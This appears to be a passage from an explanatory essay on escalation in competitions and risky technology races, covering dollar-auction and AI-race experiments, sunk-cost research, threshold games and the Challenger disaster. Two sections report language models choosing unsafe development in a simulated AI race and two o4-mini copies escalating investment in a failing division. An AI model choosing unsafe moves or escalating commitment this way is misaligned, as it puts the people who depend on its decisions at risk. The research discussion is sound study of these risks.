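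Seeing other people's losses helped more. When Hafenbrädl and Woike showed students how earlier groups had done, only one group in seven went past ten francs. Online, the same kind of information lowered the average highest bid from 42 to 34 cents. People who had played the dollar auction also gave up earlier in a different game with similar payoffs. Practice in an ordinary auction did not help, and online it was followed by higher bids.

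These results fit the arousal model but do not establish it. Hafenbrädl and Woike took no physical measurements and did not compare slow auctions with fast ones. People who bid more reported afterwards that they had felt more excited and determined, and one participant wrote of "an urge to always bid more to win the auction". But staying in longer might itself have made people more excited. The online participants also knew that their opponent was a program, so either arousal does not require a human rival or the payoffs caused much of the bidding.

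A bidder might also break a limit calmly, because they had not foreseen that bidding a few more cents could avoid a larger loss. Hafenbrädl and Woike tested this by asking some people beforehand what they would do if they had bid 48 cents for the 50-cent prize and the opponent then bid 50. Thinking about that moment in advance did not reduce their bids. This counts against simple lack of foresight, but it does not show whether bidders continue because they are excited or because the payoffs tempt them at every step.

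### An AI race in the laboratory

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied a contest in which players could skip safety precautions, unlike in the dollar auction. They recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid research, and matched them in pairs. Each person played a company in a race for "technological supremacy". The main analysis included 338 people.

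In each round, both players choose at the same time between safe and unsafe development. A safe move takes a player one step forward and an unsafe move 1.5 steps. An unsafe move also earns more immediately, with 2.4 points instead of 1 against a safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one. From the fifth round on, each round has a 20 per cent chance of being the last, so the race lasts nine rounds on average. Whoever is ahead at the end gets 100 points, worth £2, and players who are level share them.

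Each unsafe move raises a player's chance of a setback, in which the player loses everything earned in the race. Only a winner or a tied player faces this risk. The chance is the share of the player's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 per cent, a winner who moved unsafely in half the rounds has a 30 per cent chance of losing everything. One player's setback does not harm the other.

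Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their hypotheses, recording them before they collected the data. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but about 56 per cent of moves were unsafe at both levels. They also expected people's attitude to risk, measured by a choice between six gambles, to influence how often they moved unsafely, but the choice of gamble did not predict this.

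In the group with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, 64 per cent of moves were unsafe. A simple comparison of averages shows a significant difference from the other two groups, but the difference is no longer significant in regressions that account for age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk. This group also played later than the others, and 69 per cent of its members came from South Africa, compared with 23 per cent in the group with a maximum risk of 60 per cent. The lower risk may therefore not explain the whole difference.

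The findings that gave the paper its title are exploratory. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for them after the original hypotheses had failed, so a new experiment would have to confirm them.

The stronger pattern is that people were more likely to move unsafely after their rival did. In the main regression, if a player in a roughly level race has just moved safely and would otherwise have a 50 per cent chance of moving unsafely next, an unsafe move by the rival raises that chance to about 65 per cent. In the preregistered type of regression, which allows some pairs to be more unsafe than others in general, the chance rises only to about 57 per cent, and the effect narrowly misses the usual standard of significance. Some of the apparent response to the rival may therefore reflect differences between pairs.

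The evidence on falling behind is thinner, and it does not support the claim that falling behind "drives" unsafe development. After a round in which both players had moved safely, the one who was behind was more likely to turn unsafe. This result is barely significant at the usual 0.05 threshold in one version of the regression (p = 0.048), and not significant in another that leaves out the player's first move of the game (p = 0.113). Among players who had just moved unsafely against a safe rival, those who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to move unsafely again. The effect of position is also hard to separate from that of past behaviour, because unsafe moves put players ahead.

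The experiment also could not measure the effect of competition itself. Everyone had a rival and played for the same prize, so there was no comparison group without competition.

**How much of this was a mistake?** Fernández Domingos and Han also worked out what rational players would do. Their formulas give these expected earnings, in points, for players who choose one kind of move and keep to it throughout the race:

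| A player's moves | Rival's moves | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

At a maximum risk of 10 per cent, playing unsafe is better whatever the rival does, and two unsafe players earn slightly more than two safe ones. At 60 and 90 per cent, the players are in an assurance game.

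Real players can change their moves as they go, so Fernández Domingos and Han add two strategies that copy the rival's previous move, one starting safe and the other unsafe. Playing safe throughout is then no longer an equilibrium at any of the three levels of risk, because a rival can make one unsafe move at the start, play safe afterwards, and stay half a step ahead until the end. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60 per cent, this wins the whole prize with a setback risk of just under 7 per cent and earns about 103 points on average, instead of 59.

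When players can choose any of the four strategies, both move unsafely in every round in the equilibria at 10 and 60 per cent. At 90 per cent, the only equilibrium is for both to start safe and then copy each other, so neither ever moves unsafely. The equilibria can therefore explain unsafe play in the 10 and 60 per cent groups without any appeal to psychology.

Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population in which successful strategies spread. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, give the results for its main settings, which can be set beside the human figures:

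| Maximum risk | Unsafe moves in the simulation | Unsafe moves by people |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 64% |
| 60% | 98% | 56% |
| 90% | 2% | 56% |

By this standard, people were too careful in two groups and too reckless in one. Even at 90 per cent, a player who was sure that the rival would always move unsafely would do slightly better by moving unsafely too than by always playing safe. More strikingly, people's behaviour changed little even though the incentives changed a lot. The simulation matched the human data best when its players responded only weakly to their payoffs. Confusion or near-random choice could explain much of this weak response, and the experiment gives little reason to think that a drive to win explains it better.

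### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues had language models play the same two-player game. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's small model GPT-5-nano made unsafe moves 17 per cent of the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did so 33 per cent of the time, and Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite did so 83 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for people. People also differed from one another much more than most of the models differed from one race to the next.

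The models were very sensitive to their instructions. When told to play an executive with a large appetite for risk, they made unsafe moves 50 to 98 percentage points more often than when told to play a very cautious one. It is also unclear how well models understand the game. When Pham and colleagues tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it correctly answered 97 per cent of questions about the rules, but only 22 per cent of those about how a move changes the state of the race. These results describe particular models under particular prompts, so they are a poor guide to what AI systems would do in a real race.

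### From a £2 prize to companies and states

In the AI race experiment, a setback could wipe out a player's earnings from the race, but players could not lose their own money. Larger stakes might make people more careful. Hafenbrädl and Woike suggest this as a reason why bids were lower in their second online study, where the money at risk was probably a larger share of participants' expected earnings. They did not deliberately vary the stakes, so this is only a guess.

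People also overspend their own money outside the laboratory. In a penny auction, bidders pay a fee for every bid, which they lose if they don't win. *The Sunk-Cost Fallacy in Penny Auctions* (Augenblick, 2015) analysed 166,000 such auctions on the website Swoopo. The company lost money on more than half of them, yet its total revenue was far above what theory predicts. Augenblick attributes this to customers becoming more willing to bid as their sunk costs, the money they cannot recover, grow. The sums were still tiny compared with the cost of developing AI or weapons.

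Companies also usually have more time to decide than people in these experiments. Hafenbrädl and Woike's bidders watched a timer run down after every bid, and players in the AI race had two minutes for each decision. A company usually has weeks or months, and its managers can consult colleagues, which may help if the advantage of two-person teams carries over to larger organisations. Arousal is therefore more plausible as a cause of escalation in the last days before a product launch or during a military crisis than over years of research. But the most reliable remedy in the laboratory was to play again after losing, and a developer whose technology causes a catastrophe may not get a second try. Learning from other people's losses is safer, if there are comparable cases.

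The participants were also unlike the people who run companies and governments. Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people, but 131 did not finish, mostly because they ran out of time. The executives in Hafenbrädl and Woike's study are a closer match, and they overbid too, but the study had only seven groups of them. Leaders of real races have also come through years of competition, which may have selected for people especially reluctant to quit.

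Outside the laboratory, spending more than a prize is worth can make sense. Hafenbrädl and Woike mention that a company may want a reputation for fighting hard, or may hope to leave its rival too weak for the next contest. Their experiments excluded such motives, so it is easier to call overbidding a mistake there than in an expensive takeover or weapons programme. Costanza argues that real arms races should be even harder to escape than the dollar auction, because states are unsure what the prize is worth and what the bids will cost. That is plausible, but uncertainty about the cost could also frighten a government into stopping early.

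Another limit of the AI race experiment, which matters most for catastrophic risks, is that the loser is always safe. When the maximum risk is 90 per cent, a player who starts by playing safe and then copies an unsafe rival finishes a nine-round race half a step behind and earns about 17 points, while the winner can expect only 12, so losing on purpose is the better strategy. A company may be in that position if its rival releases a faulty product, but not if its rival causes a disaster that kills everyone.

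## Why do people carry on once they have invested?

Past spending can lead a developer to continue past a safe point even without a rival. Sunk costs are the same whether a project stops or continues, so they are not in themselves a reason to do either. Many people seem to treat them as a reason to continue, and psychologists have studied the resulting behavior, called escalation of commitment, for fifty years.

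### Staw's experiment and its replications

In Barry Staw's 1976 study, 240 students at the University of Illinois played a financial executive at a company with falling profits. Some chose whether the consumer products or industrial products division would get $10 million for research. Others read that an earlier executive had made this choice. Everyone then saw five years of results, in which either the chosen division had recovered while the other declined, or the reverse. Finally, the students divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

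Students who had picked a division themselves and then seen it do badly gave it the most money, about $13.1 million on average. Staw attributed this to self-justification, arguing that people put more money into a failing choice to avoid admitting that they had chosen badly.

Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues repeated the experiment with 400 people from an online panel (*A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, 2025). The table shows the average amount, in millions of dollars, that people put into the division that had received the first investment.

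| Who made the first choice | Results since then | Staw | Dhanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant | Bad | 13.1 | 8.4 |
| The participant | Good | 9.2 | 11.5 |
| Someone else | Bad | 9.4 | 7.0 |
| Someone else | Good | 8.4 | 9.0 |

In the replication, people again gave more to their own choices, by about $2 million, or 0.41 standard deviations. But bad results made them give less, whoever had made the first choice. The study therefore supports the idea that people are attached to their own decisions, but not Staw's more surprising finding that failure strengthens this attachment.

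Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (Economics and Business Review, 2021) found even less. Their 365 Polish-speaking participants gave more to whichever division was doing well, and it made no difference who had chosen it. This is the failed replication that FORRT lists. However, the study left out a step in which Staw's students wrote down their reasons for the first decision. If people escalate to justify themselves, that step may have been important.

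Even the $2 million gap may not come from self-justification. In *Preference-based escalation*, Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey point out that people who made the first choice mostly prefer the division they chose, while people who inherited a choice are split between those who like it and those who don't. Suppose everyone gives $12 million to the division they prefer and $8 million to the other, regardless of what happened before. If all the choosers prefer the original division and the inheritors are evenly split, the choosers give it $12 million and the inheritors give it $10 million on average. This produces the whole gap without anyone defending a past decision.

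### Tickets, planes and ski trips

Other experiments vary how much people have already spent. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, sold season tickets for a university theatre at the full price of $15 or at a discount of $2 or $7. Over the first half of the season, people who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the discount groups. The prices were assigned at random, so the difference cannot be explained by keener theatregoers choosing to pay more.

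The result is less solid than its fame suggests. It is based on 54 people, and the differences are significant only in a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. The differences also disappeared in the second half of the season, and a $7 discount had no more effect than a $2 one.

In a second experiment, students imagined running an airline company that had put $10 million into a plane invisible to radar. With the project 90 per cent complete, a competitor began selling a faster and cheaper one. Of 48 students, 41 would have spent the last 10 per cent of the budget anyway. In another version, the company had spent nothing and an employee proposed using $1 million to build such a plane. Only 10 of 60 students agreed. Students told that the company had already invested also rated the plane's chance of commercial success higher, at 41 out of 100 rather than 34.

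These two versions differ in more than the sunk cost. Spending a million dollars to finish a plane is less risky than spending a million to start one. When Arkes and Blumer raised the cost of the new plane to $10 million, so that it would not seem cheap and inferior, again only 10 of 60 students agreed. But those students had to approve ten times as much new spending, so the result doesn't settle whether the sunk cost explains the difference.

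In another of their questions, students imagined they had paid for two non-refundable ski trips on the same weekend, one for $100 and one for $50. They were told to assume they would enjoy the cheaper trip more, yet 33 of 61 picked the expensive one. Sunk costs may not fully explain this, because 44 of 86 other students also picked the $100 trip when they imagined winning either one in a radio contest and so had paid for neither. Many people may have taken the higher price as a sign of a better trip.

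### What keeps people in

Prospect theory, developed by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, offers an explanation that does not depend on pride. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point, and each further dollar lost hurts less than the one before. Suppose the pain of a loss is the square root of its size in millions of dollars. A firm that has lost $9 million can stop, or spend another $7 million for a 30 per cent chance of getting $16 million back and breaking even. This bet loses $2.2 million on average. But stopping means 3 units of pain for certain, while continuing means a 70 per cent chance of 4 units, or 2.8 on average, so the firm continues. A firm with no earlier losses would turn down the same bet.

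People also dislike waste. Arkes and Blumer asked students which of two identical frozen dinners they would eat if they had to throw the other away. Of the 89 who answered, 21 chose the one that had cost $5 and only 2 chose the one that had cost $3. The same dislike can stop people from buying something better. In another question, students imagined that a bankrupt competitor was offering them a superior printing press for $10,000. Among those told they had just spent $200,000 on delivery trucks, 49 would buy the press and 15 would not. Among those told they had just spent the money on a press of their own, 43 would buy it and 38 would not. A developer that has just paid for one system might also turn down a safer replacement.

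Being close to finishing may matter more than how much has already been spent. Conlon and Garland (1993), in *The Role of Project Completion Information in Resource Allocation Decisions*, varied the money spent and the share of the work completed separately, and concluded that completion may outweigh any effect of sunk costs. *Too Close to Quit* (1998) repeated the comparison with bank managers, Chinese graduate students and MBA students. Completion strongly influenced all three groups, and there was no sign of a typical sunk-cost effect. Technologies with a definite goal, such as a first working bomb, should therefore be harder to abandon near the end than technologies that improve indefinitely. If AI developers come to see human-level AI as a definite goal, they may also find it harder to stop as they get close.

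Finally, people may fear looking inconsistent. Unlike self-justification, this depends on an audience. A manager who privately accepts that a project has failed may still defend it in public.

In their 2012 meta-analysis, *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, Sleesman, Conlon, McNamara and Miles found support for many of these proposed causes rather than for a single dominant one. But a meta-analysis can be no better than the studies in it, and most experiments on escalation have used imaginary scenarios, which is a serious weakness. Białek and colleagues report that Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2020) found that the same people showed a sunk-cost effect in hypothetical scenarios and the reverse in their actual behaviour. Bogdanov (2026) reports that several direct replications also failed to find that mental effort works like a sunk cost.

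The effect sometimes appears with real rewards. Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020), in *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, had people earn entry to a lottery by working on a task, then offered them a plainly better lottery. Twenty-three per cent kept the original. The endowment effect, people's tendency to value things more because they own them, explained about a third of this. In an experiment modelled on Staw's, Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, found that people reacted differently to bad news when it meant a financial loss and they had made the investment themselves. Overall, the completion effect and an attachment to one's own choices have better support than the idea that people respond to failure by spending more.

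### When carrying on makes sense

A different objection from economists is that much apparent escalation is rational. McAfee, Mialon and Mialon argue in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (2010) that past spending can provide information, affect reputation, and leave too little time or money to start anything else.

Past spending can provide information about whether to continue. Suppose a fault lies in one of ten places, each equally likely. Checking a place costs $1 million, and finding the fault is worth $4 million. Starting the search is a mistake, because it takes 5.5 checks on average. But after four failures, only six places are left and the average falls to 3.5 more checks, so finishing is worthwhile. The $4 million already spent can't be recovered, but the checks it paid for ruled out four places. This assumes that the fault exists. If each failure suggests that there is nothing to find, the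 four failures are a reason to stop.

Carrying on can also keep an option open. If a project costs $1 million for another year and has a 20 per cent chance of producing something worth $8 million, continuing is worth $600,000 on average. It will still fail four times out of five, and the last million will then look wasted. Stopping may also be hard to reverse, since the team disperses and takes its knowledge with it. Northcraft and Wolf (1984), in *Dollars, Sense, and Sunk Costs*, propose judging a project by the expected return on the costs still to come. That return can be excellent even for a half-finished project that should never have been started.

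To tell bias from good reasons, researchers need cases where people have spent different amounts but face the same prospects. They can create such cases by giving random discounts on theatre tickets. Camerer and Weber re-examined a study which found that, even after allowing for performance, American basketball teams gave more playing time to players they had drafted early. A team might have drafted a player early because it knew something that the statistics missed. When Camerer and Weber controlled for such explanations, the effect shrank but did not disappear.

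Another test is to change the decision-maker. If a project is worth continuing, a successor with the same information should continue it too. In *Escalation at the Credit Window* (1997), Staw, Barsade and Koput found that Californian banks wrote off more bad loans after their senior managers changed. This suggests the old managers had been slow to admit losses, although new managers also have a reason to take losses early, when they can blame their predecessors.

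For a dangerous technology, all these good reasons concern the developer's own gains. If finishing a half-built system costs little but brings a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, the low remaining cost is almost irrelevant to whether to finish. Past success can even be a reason for caution, because a firm with valuable products has more to lose in a disaster than one whose investments have failed.

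### Who can stop a project?

Continuing a project can be rational for a manager and bad for the organisation. Kanodia, Bushman and Dickhaut argued in 1989 that escalation can occur because stopping reveals that the manager chose badly, while continuing hides it for a time. Suppose a manager will lose a promotion if a project ends, but has a 30 per cent chance of saving both the project and the promotion if it continues. The manager will want to continue even if the company can expect a loss. Boards usually have the authority to overrule such a manager, but they often depend on the manager for information.

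Debt can give owners a similar motive. If a company owes $10 billion and its assets are worth $8 billion, its owners get nothing by closing it. Suppose the company could instead take a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of making the assets worth $20 billion and a 90 per cent chance of making them worthless. The gamble would cut the assets' expected value to $2 billion, but the owners would prefer it because they would get $1 billion on average, while the lenders would bear the loss.

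Public projects also gain supporters. In 1981, when the US Congress reviewed funding for the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway, Senator Jeremiah Denton argued that ending a project that had already cost $1.1 billion would be an "unconscionable mishandling of taxpayers' dollars." The waterway runs through Alabama, the state Denton represented. As Arkes and Blumer acknowledge, the senators who defended the project may have had other motives, but they evidently expected the sunk-cost argument to persuade people.

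Developers can use the same expectation as a strategy. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who wanted to get new plants under construction before opponents noticed, because nobody would stop them once there were "a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground". Investing early is then a way to keep later decision-makers from stopping the project. It also makes staff, suppliers and budgets depend on the work, and these can outlast its original purpose, as when the Manhattan Project continued after Germany's defeat.

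In *Is Sunk Cost Fallacy a Fallacy?*, Gwern Branwen concludes that sunk costs are probably a problem in big organisations but finds few clear signs of a problem elsewhere. This fits the experiments reasonably well. An organisation can keep investing in a failing project even if none of its members misjudges a sunk cost, because the people who know most about the project often lose most when it ends. Punishing managers for persisting too long could backfire if it leads them to give up on good projects. Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester found in experiments with innovation managers that these two mistakes have different effects on how a manager handles the next project.

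### Language models as investors

Companies have begun to use AI systems for decisions of this kind, and the systems learned from text by people who may themselves keep investing in failing choices. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) reports 6,500 trials with o4-mini, a small OpenAI model. When the model did Staw's task alone, it gave successful divisions more than $14 million, whether it had chosen them itself or inherited them. It gave failing divisions much less, an average of $4.7 million if it had chosen them and $5.2 million if it had inherited them, so it did not favour its own failing choices.

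In the next study, the model advised a vice-president. In 500 trials, it never supported a plan to put more money into a failing division. In another 500, it supported moving money out of the failing division only 63 times, though it usually supported moving money out of a successful one. That would be strange advice and may reflect a problem in how Barkett and colleagues coded the answers.

Two copies of the model then discussed a failing investment over three rounds of messages. They escalated in 249 of 251 trials when they were equals, and in 115 of 249 when one was in charge and the other only advised. This is the most worrying result, since many AI systems now work in teams, but the reported figures are inconsistent. The average share given to the consumer division was 46 per cent in one group and 99 per cent in the other, so the overall average should be about 73 per cent, but it is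 reported as 49. Until someone repeats the experiment, it is weak evidence that discussion between models causes escalation.

In the last study, the model played a vice-president of finance who had championed a declining division for more than twenty years, was going through a divorce and had a child's college fees to pay. On average, it gave that division 69 per cent of a $50 million budget. But the character also held stock options tied to the division, which gave him or her a financial reason to support it. The study also had no comparison group without these pressures, so the model may have been following the character's incentives rather than showing a bias.

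### "If I don't build it, someone else will"

People who have invested nothing can also persuade themselves to continue. In June 2025 Elon Musk, who had once called AI far more dangerous than nuclear weapons, explained why he had joined the race anyway by saying "it's happening whether I do it or not". *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes this remark and explains the reasoning behind it. An AI researcher may expect the technology to be disastrous and still think that resigning would barely change the odds of disaster, while staying brings a large salary and perhaps a place on the winning side.

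The argument is sound if others would build the same thing just as soon and just as dangerously, and if one developer's restraint would not influence them. Firms below the competitive stopping point in *Racing to Ruin* are in this position. The argument fails if an extra developer speeds up the race or becomes another possible source of disaster, or if rivals would also stop when one developer did.

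That last condition matters most when there are many rivals. Suppose nine other firms each have a 50 per cent chance of building the technology, independently of one another. The chance that none of them does is about one in 500, so one firm's restraint looks pointless. But if there is a 20 per cent chance that all nine would follow a firm that stopped, restraint is about a hundred times more likely to work. Its chance of working therefore depends on how closely the firms watch each other, as well as on how many there are.

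If all ten firms go ahead because each expects the other nine to, they make each other's predictions true. In an assurance game, each firm would stop if it expected the others to stop, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it would go ahead regardless. In both games, the expectation that others will go ahead implies only that stopping alone is useless, so it is no reason to refuse a joint stop.

For individual employees, the mistake is often to treat a small effect as no effect. Suppose 1,000 engineers together add 10 percentage points to the risk of a disaster that would kill all eight billion people on Earth. Each engineer's equal share of the added risk is one in 10,000, or 800,000 expected deaths. An engineer's effect is smaller if the company could hire someone almost as good, and an engineer who makes the system safer may reduce the total risk. These are reasons to estimate the effect rather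 than assume it is zero.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that most developers build AI mainly because others will build it anyway. They note that AI researchers now often say China would otherwise get there first, but did not give this reason when OpenAI began. Someone who builds only because others will should also be keen to stop everyone at once, so *Making Sense of the Death Race* suggests checking whether developers at least raise the idea of an international treaty. Musk's own explanation included another motive, that he would "rather be a participant" than a spectator.

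## Why is an uncertain limit so easy to pass?

The rational rivals in the economic models went too far even though they knew how dangerous each step was. Developers have even less reason to stop when the limit is uncertain, and they can persuade themselves that it is further away than it is.

### From a cliff to a slope

Suppose two developers know that one of the next twenty steps would cause a disaster, and that each step is equally likely to be the one. The developer who takes a step gains 10, even if that step causes the disaster. If the disaster happens, each developer loses 105 and development ends.

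If both knew that the limit lay at the fifteenth step, they would take fourteen steps and stop. They would not need an agreement, because neither would accept a loss of 105 to gain 10.

Uncertainty spreads that loss over all twenty steps. The first step has a one-in-twenty chance of causing the disaster, so the developer that takes it loses only 5.25 on average. With k steps left, a developer that counts only its own loss continues while 105/k is below 10, meaning while at least eleven steps are left. The developers therefore take ten steps, unless disaster comes first, and run a total risk of 50 per cent.

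A developer that counted both developers' losses would compare a gain of 10 from each step with an expected loss of 210/k. Even for the first step, that loss would be 10.5, so no step would be worth taking. If the two developers share the ten steps equally, each earns an average of 38.75 and loses an average of 52.5, so both would have done better never to start. If they had known where the limit was, each would have earned an average of 47.5 at no risk.

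The developers would not need to know exactly where the limit was to stop before it. If they knew it lay within a particular range of ten steps, the first step into that range would carry an expected loss of 10.5 for whoever took it, and both would stop before the range. If the range were eleven steps long, the expected loss would be about 9.5, and they would take the step.

### Known and uncertain limits in the laboratory

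In 2008 the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced a game in which a group has to pay to avoid a disaster. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which later reused the game, describes the rules. Six people with €40 each had to collect €120 over ten rounds, each giving €0, €2 or €4 per round. If they reached the target, they kept whatever they had not given. If they missed it, they lost that money with a probability of 10, 50 or 90 per cent, depending on the version.

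If every player gives an equal share of the target, each keeps €20. If nobody gives anything, each can expect €36 at a risk of 10 per cent, €20 at 50 per cent and €4 at 90 per cent. So only the groups facing a 90 per cent risk had a clear reason to give, and only about half of them reached the target. An uncertain limit cannot explain why the rest failed, because everyone knew the target. Lack of communication may be part of the reason. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes a later experiment by Tavoni and colleagues in which groups did much better when players could announce how much they meant to give.

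In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) let players make such announcements and varied what the players knew about the danger. They put 400 students into groups of ten, with ten groups for each of four versions of the game. Each player could buy up to ten poker chips at 10 cents each and up to ten more at €1 each, and every chip bought paid 5 cents to each player in the group. If the group bought too few chips, every player lost €15.

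When the limit was 150 chips, eight of the ten groups reached it, and the other two failed because one person in each gave far less than promised. When the limit was known but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups succeeded. When the limit could be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, all ten failed. Nine gave too little to have any chance of success, and the tenth had a 7 per cent chance. All ten groups also failed when both the limit and the loss were uncertain.

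Pledges also became less reliable when the limit was uncertain. When players knew both the limit and the loss, 98 per cent gave at least as much as they had pledged. When they knew the loss but were uncertain of the limit, groups pledged 158 chips on average and gave 77.

The payoffs mostly explain why players pass an uncertain limit. If nine players have given 135 chips towards a known limit of 150, the tenth can buy the missing fifteen for €6 and avoid a loss of €15. If the limit could be anywhere between 100 and 200, each extra chip in that range reduces the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That is worth 15 cents to the buyer, or 20 cents with the chip's ordinary return, which is less than the €1 price of an expensive chip. But the same chip is worth €2 to the ten players together, so a group that could bind its members would have bought all 200.

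The same reasoning predicts how narrow the range must be for people to cooperate. If the limit is somewhere in a range of w chips, one more chip reduces the buyer's expected loss by 15/w euros. An expensive chip costs 95 cents after its return of 5 cents, so buying it is worthwhile only if w is at most 15/0.95, or about 15.8. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested this with five ranges and ten groups for each.

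| Where the limit could lie | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145–155 version each had at least a 30 per cent chance of escaping. Cooperation therefore broke down between ranges of ten and twenty chips, as the theory predicts. The results for the known limit and the widest range match those from 2012 exactly, so they probably come from the same groups and do not independently confirm the earlier findings.

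Hurlstone and colleagues ran an independent test in which 240 participants played in groups of six over ten rounds, so they could see whether others were keeping their promises. When the limit was $120, groups had a 90 per cent chance of avoiding disaster. When it could be anywhere from $0 to $240, the chance fell to 42 per cent. This drop is large, but smaller than in the single-round games.

Two other sets of groups began with the same wide range and received an unexpected warning halfway through. A warning that narrowed the range to between $84 and $156 did not help, leaving those groups with a 38 per cent chance. Groups whose warning narrowed it to between $108 and $132 had a 61 per cent chance. With only ten groups of each kind, the difference between this and the 42 per cent chance for groups that received no warning is not statistically significant, although the groups warned of the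 narrower range did give significantly more after the warning than those that received none.

A low success rate in this experiment does not always indicate overshoot. With the widest range, a group that could bind its members would have done best to give about $107 in total and accept a 56 per cent chance of disaster. The actual groups gave $101, whereas purely selfish players would have given about $11. Overshoot is clearer after the narrow warning, when $22 each would have removed all risk but only two of the ten groups gave that much. Most aimed for about $20 each, the middle of the range, which left a 50 per cent chance of disaster.

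Warnings may also come too late. Hurlstone and colleagues point out that the best way to learn where a limit lies is to get closer to it, and by then there may not be time to stop.

The players in all these games knew the range and the odds, but developers of a new technology may know neither. A short review of such experiments in *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* found mixed evidence on whether this makes matters worse. Players also had to pay for safety, while a developer that stops gives up a future gain. People often mind paying more than they mind missing a gain, so restraint might come more easily to developers than to these players. But the last developer to hold back might become rich, an incentive the players didn't have.

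### How judgements of the limit drift

The explanation so far doesn't require anyone to misjudge the odds, but people do misjudge them, and they tend to err in the dangerous direction. *On the Provision of Public Goods* (Dannenberg, Löschel, Paolacci and colleagues, 2015) reviews experiments in which people take from a shared resource of unknown size. The less certain people are about its size, the more they overestimate it, and so they take too much. One proposed reason is optimism. Another is that people mistake a wider range of possible sizes for a larger average size.

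Experience can make such errors worse. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets, which two rubber O-rings should have sealed. NASA and Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had not expected hot gas to touch these rings. As tests and flights revealed damage to them, NASA and Thiokol increased the amount they considered acceptable, according to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident.

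The Commission's report traces how this happened. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded a ring by 0.053 inches, but the review for the next flight did not mention it. When rings were damaged again in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that the erosion could go no deeper than 0.090 inches. A laboratory test had shown that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches missing, so NASA accepted the risk and kept flying. A later analysis lowered the predicted maximum to 0.070 inches, but a ring lost 0.171 inches on a flight in April 1985. NASA then formally restricted further launches, but its booster manager waived the restriction six times in a row before Challenger's last flight.

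Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, compared this reasoning to "a kind of Russian roulette". Each safe return seemed to show that the damage did not matter, but a run of safe returns is weak evidence of that. The shuttle had flown 24 times before Challenger's last flight. Even if every flight had carried a 4 per cent risk of disaster, the chance of 24 safe returns in a row would have been 38 per cent. In the twenty-step example, each safe step raises the risk of the next one. After ten safe steps, the chance that the next step causes the disaster has doubled from 5 to 10 per cent.

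On the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 53°F, the temperature at the coldest previous launch. The forecast for the next morning was about 26°F. The Presidential Commission found that Thiokol's managers reversed the engineers' advice and that the officials who made the final decision never heard about it. The flight record supported the engineers. O-rings had suffered heat damage on all four flights with joint temperatures of 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty flights at 66°F or above. The pattern is hard to see from the flights with damage alone, and neither NASA nor Thiokol had analysed the full record.

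In a 1996 book on the launch decision, the sociologist Diane Vaughan described the growing tolerance of O-ring damage as normalisation of deviance. She argued that the people involved were mostly following NASA's procedures and did not knowingly gamble with lives. The Commission put more blame on poor communication and management. Its view has dominated later accounts, according to *Power to Explore*, a history of the NASA centre that managed the boosters. The two explanations are compatible, because people who have come to see a problem as normal have little reason to report it to their superiors.

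People at NASA and Thiokol had warning signs but came to read them as evidence of safety. A NASA memo of January 1978 had already called a proper seal "mandatory to prevent hot gas leaks and resulting catastrophic failure". If they had merely been ignorant, more information should have helped. Instead, each new case of minor damage could make them more confident.

### Commercial pressure

A developer may also have reasons not to search hard for the limit. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both cases, software known as MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty reading from a single sensor. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's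 engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and very weak oversight by the Federal Aviation Administration.

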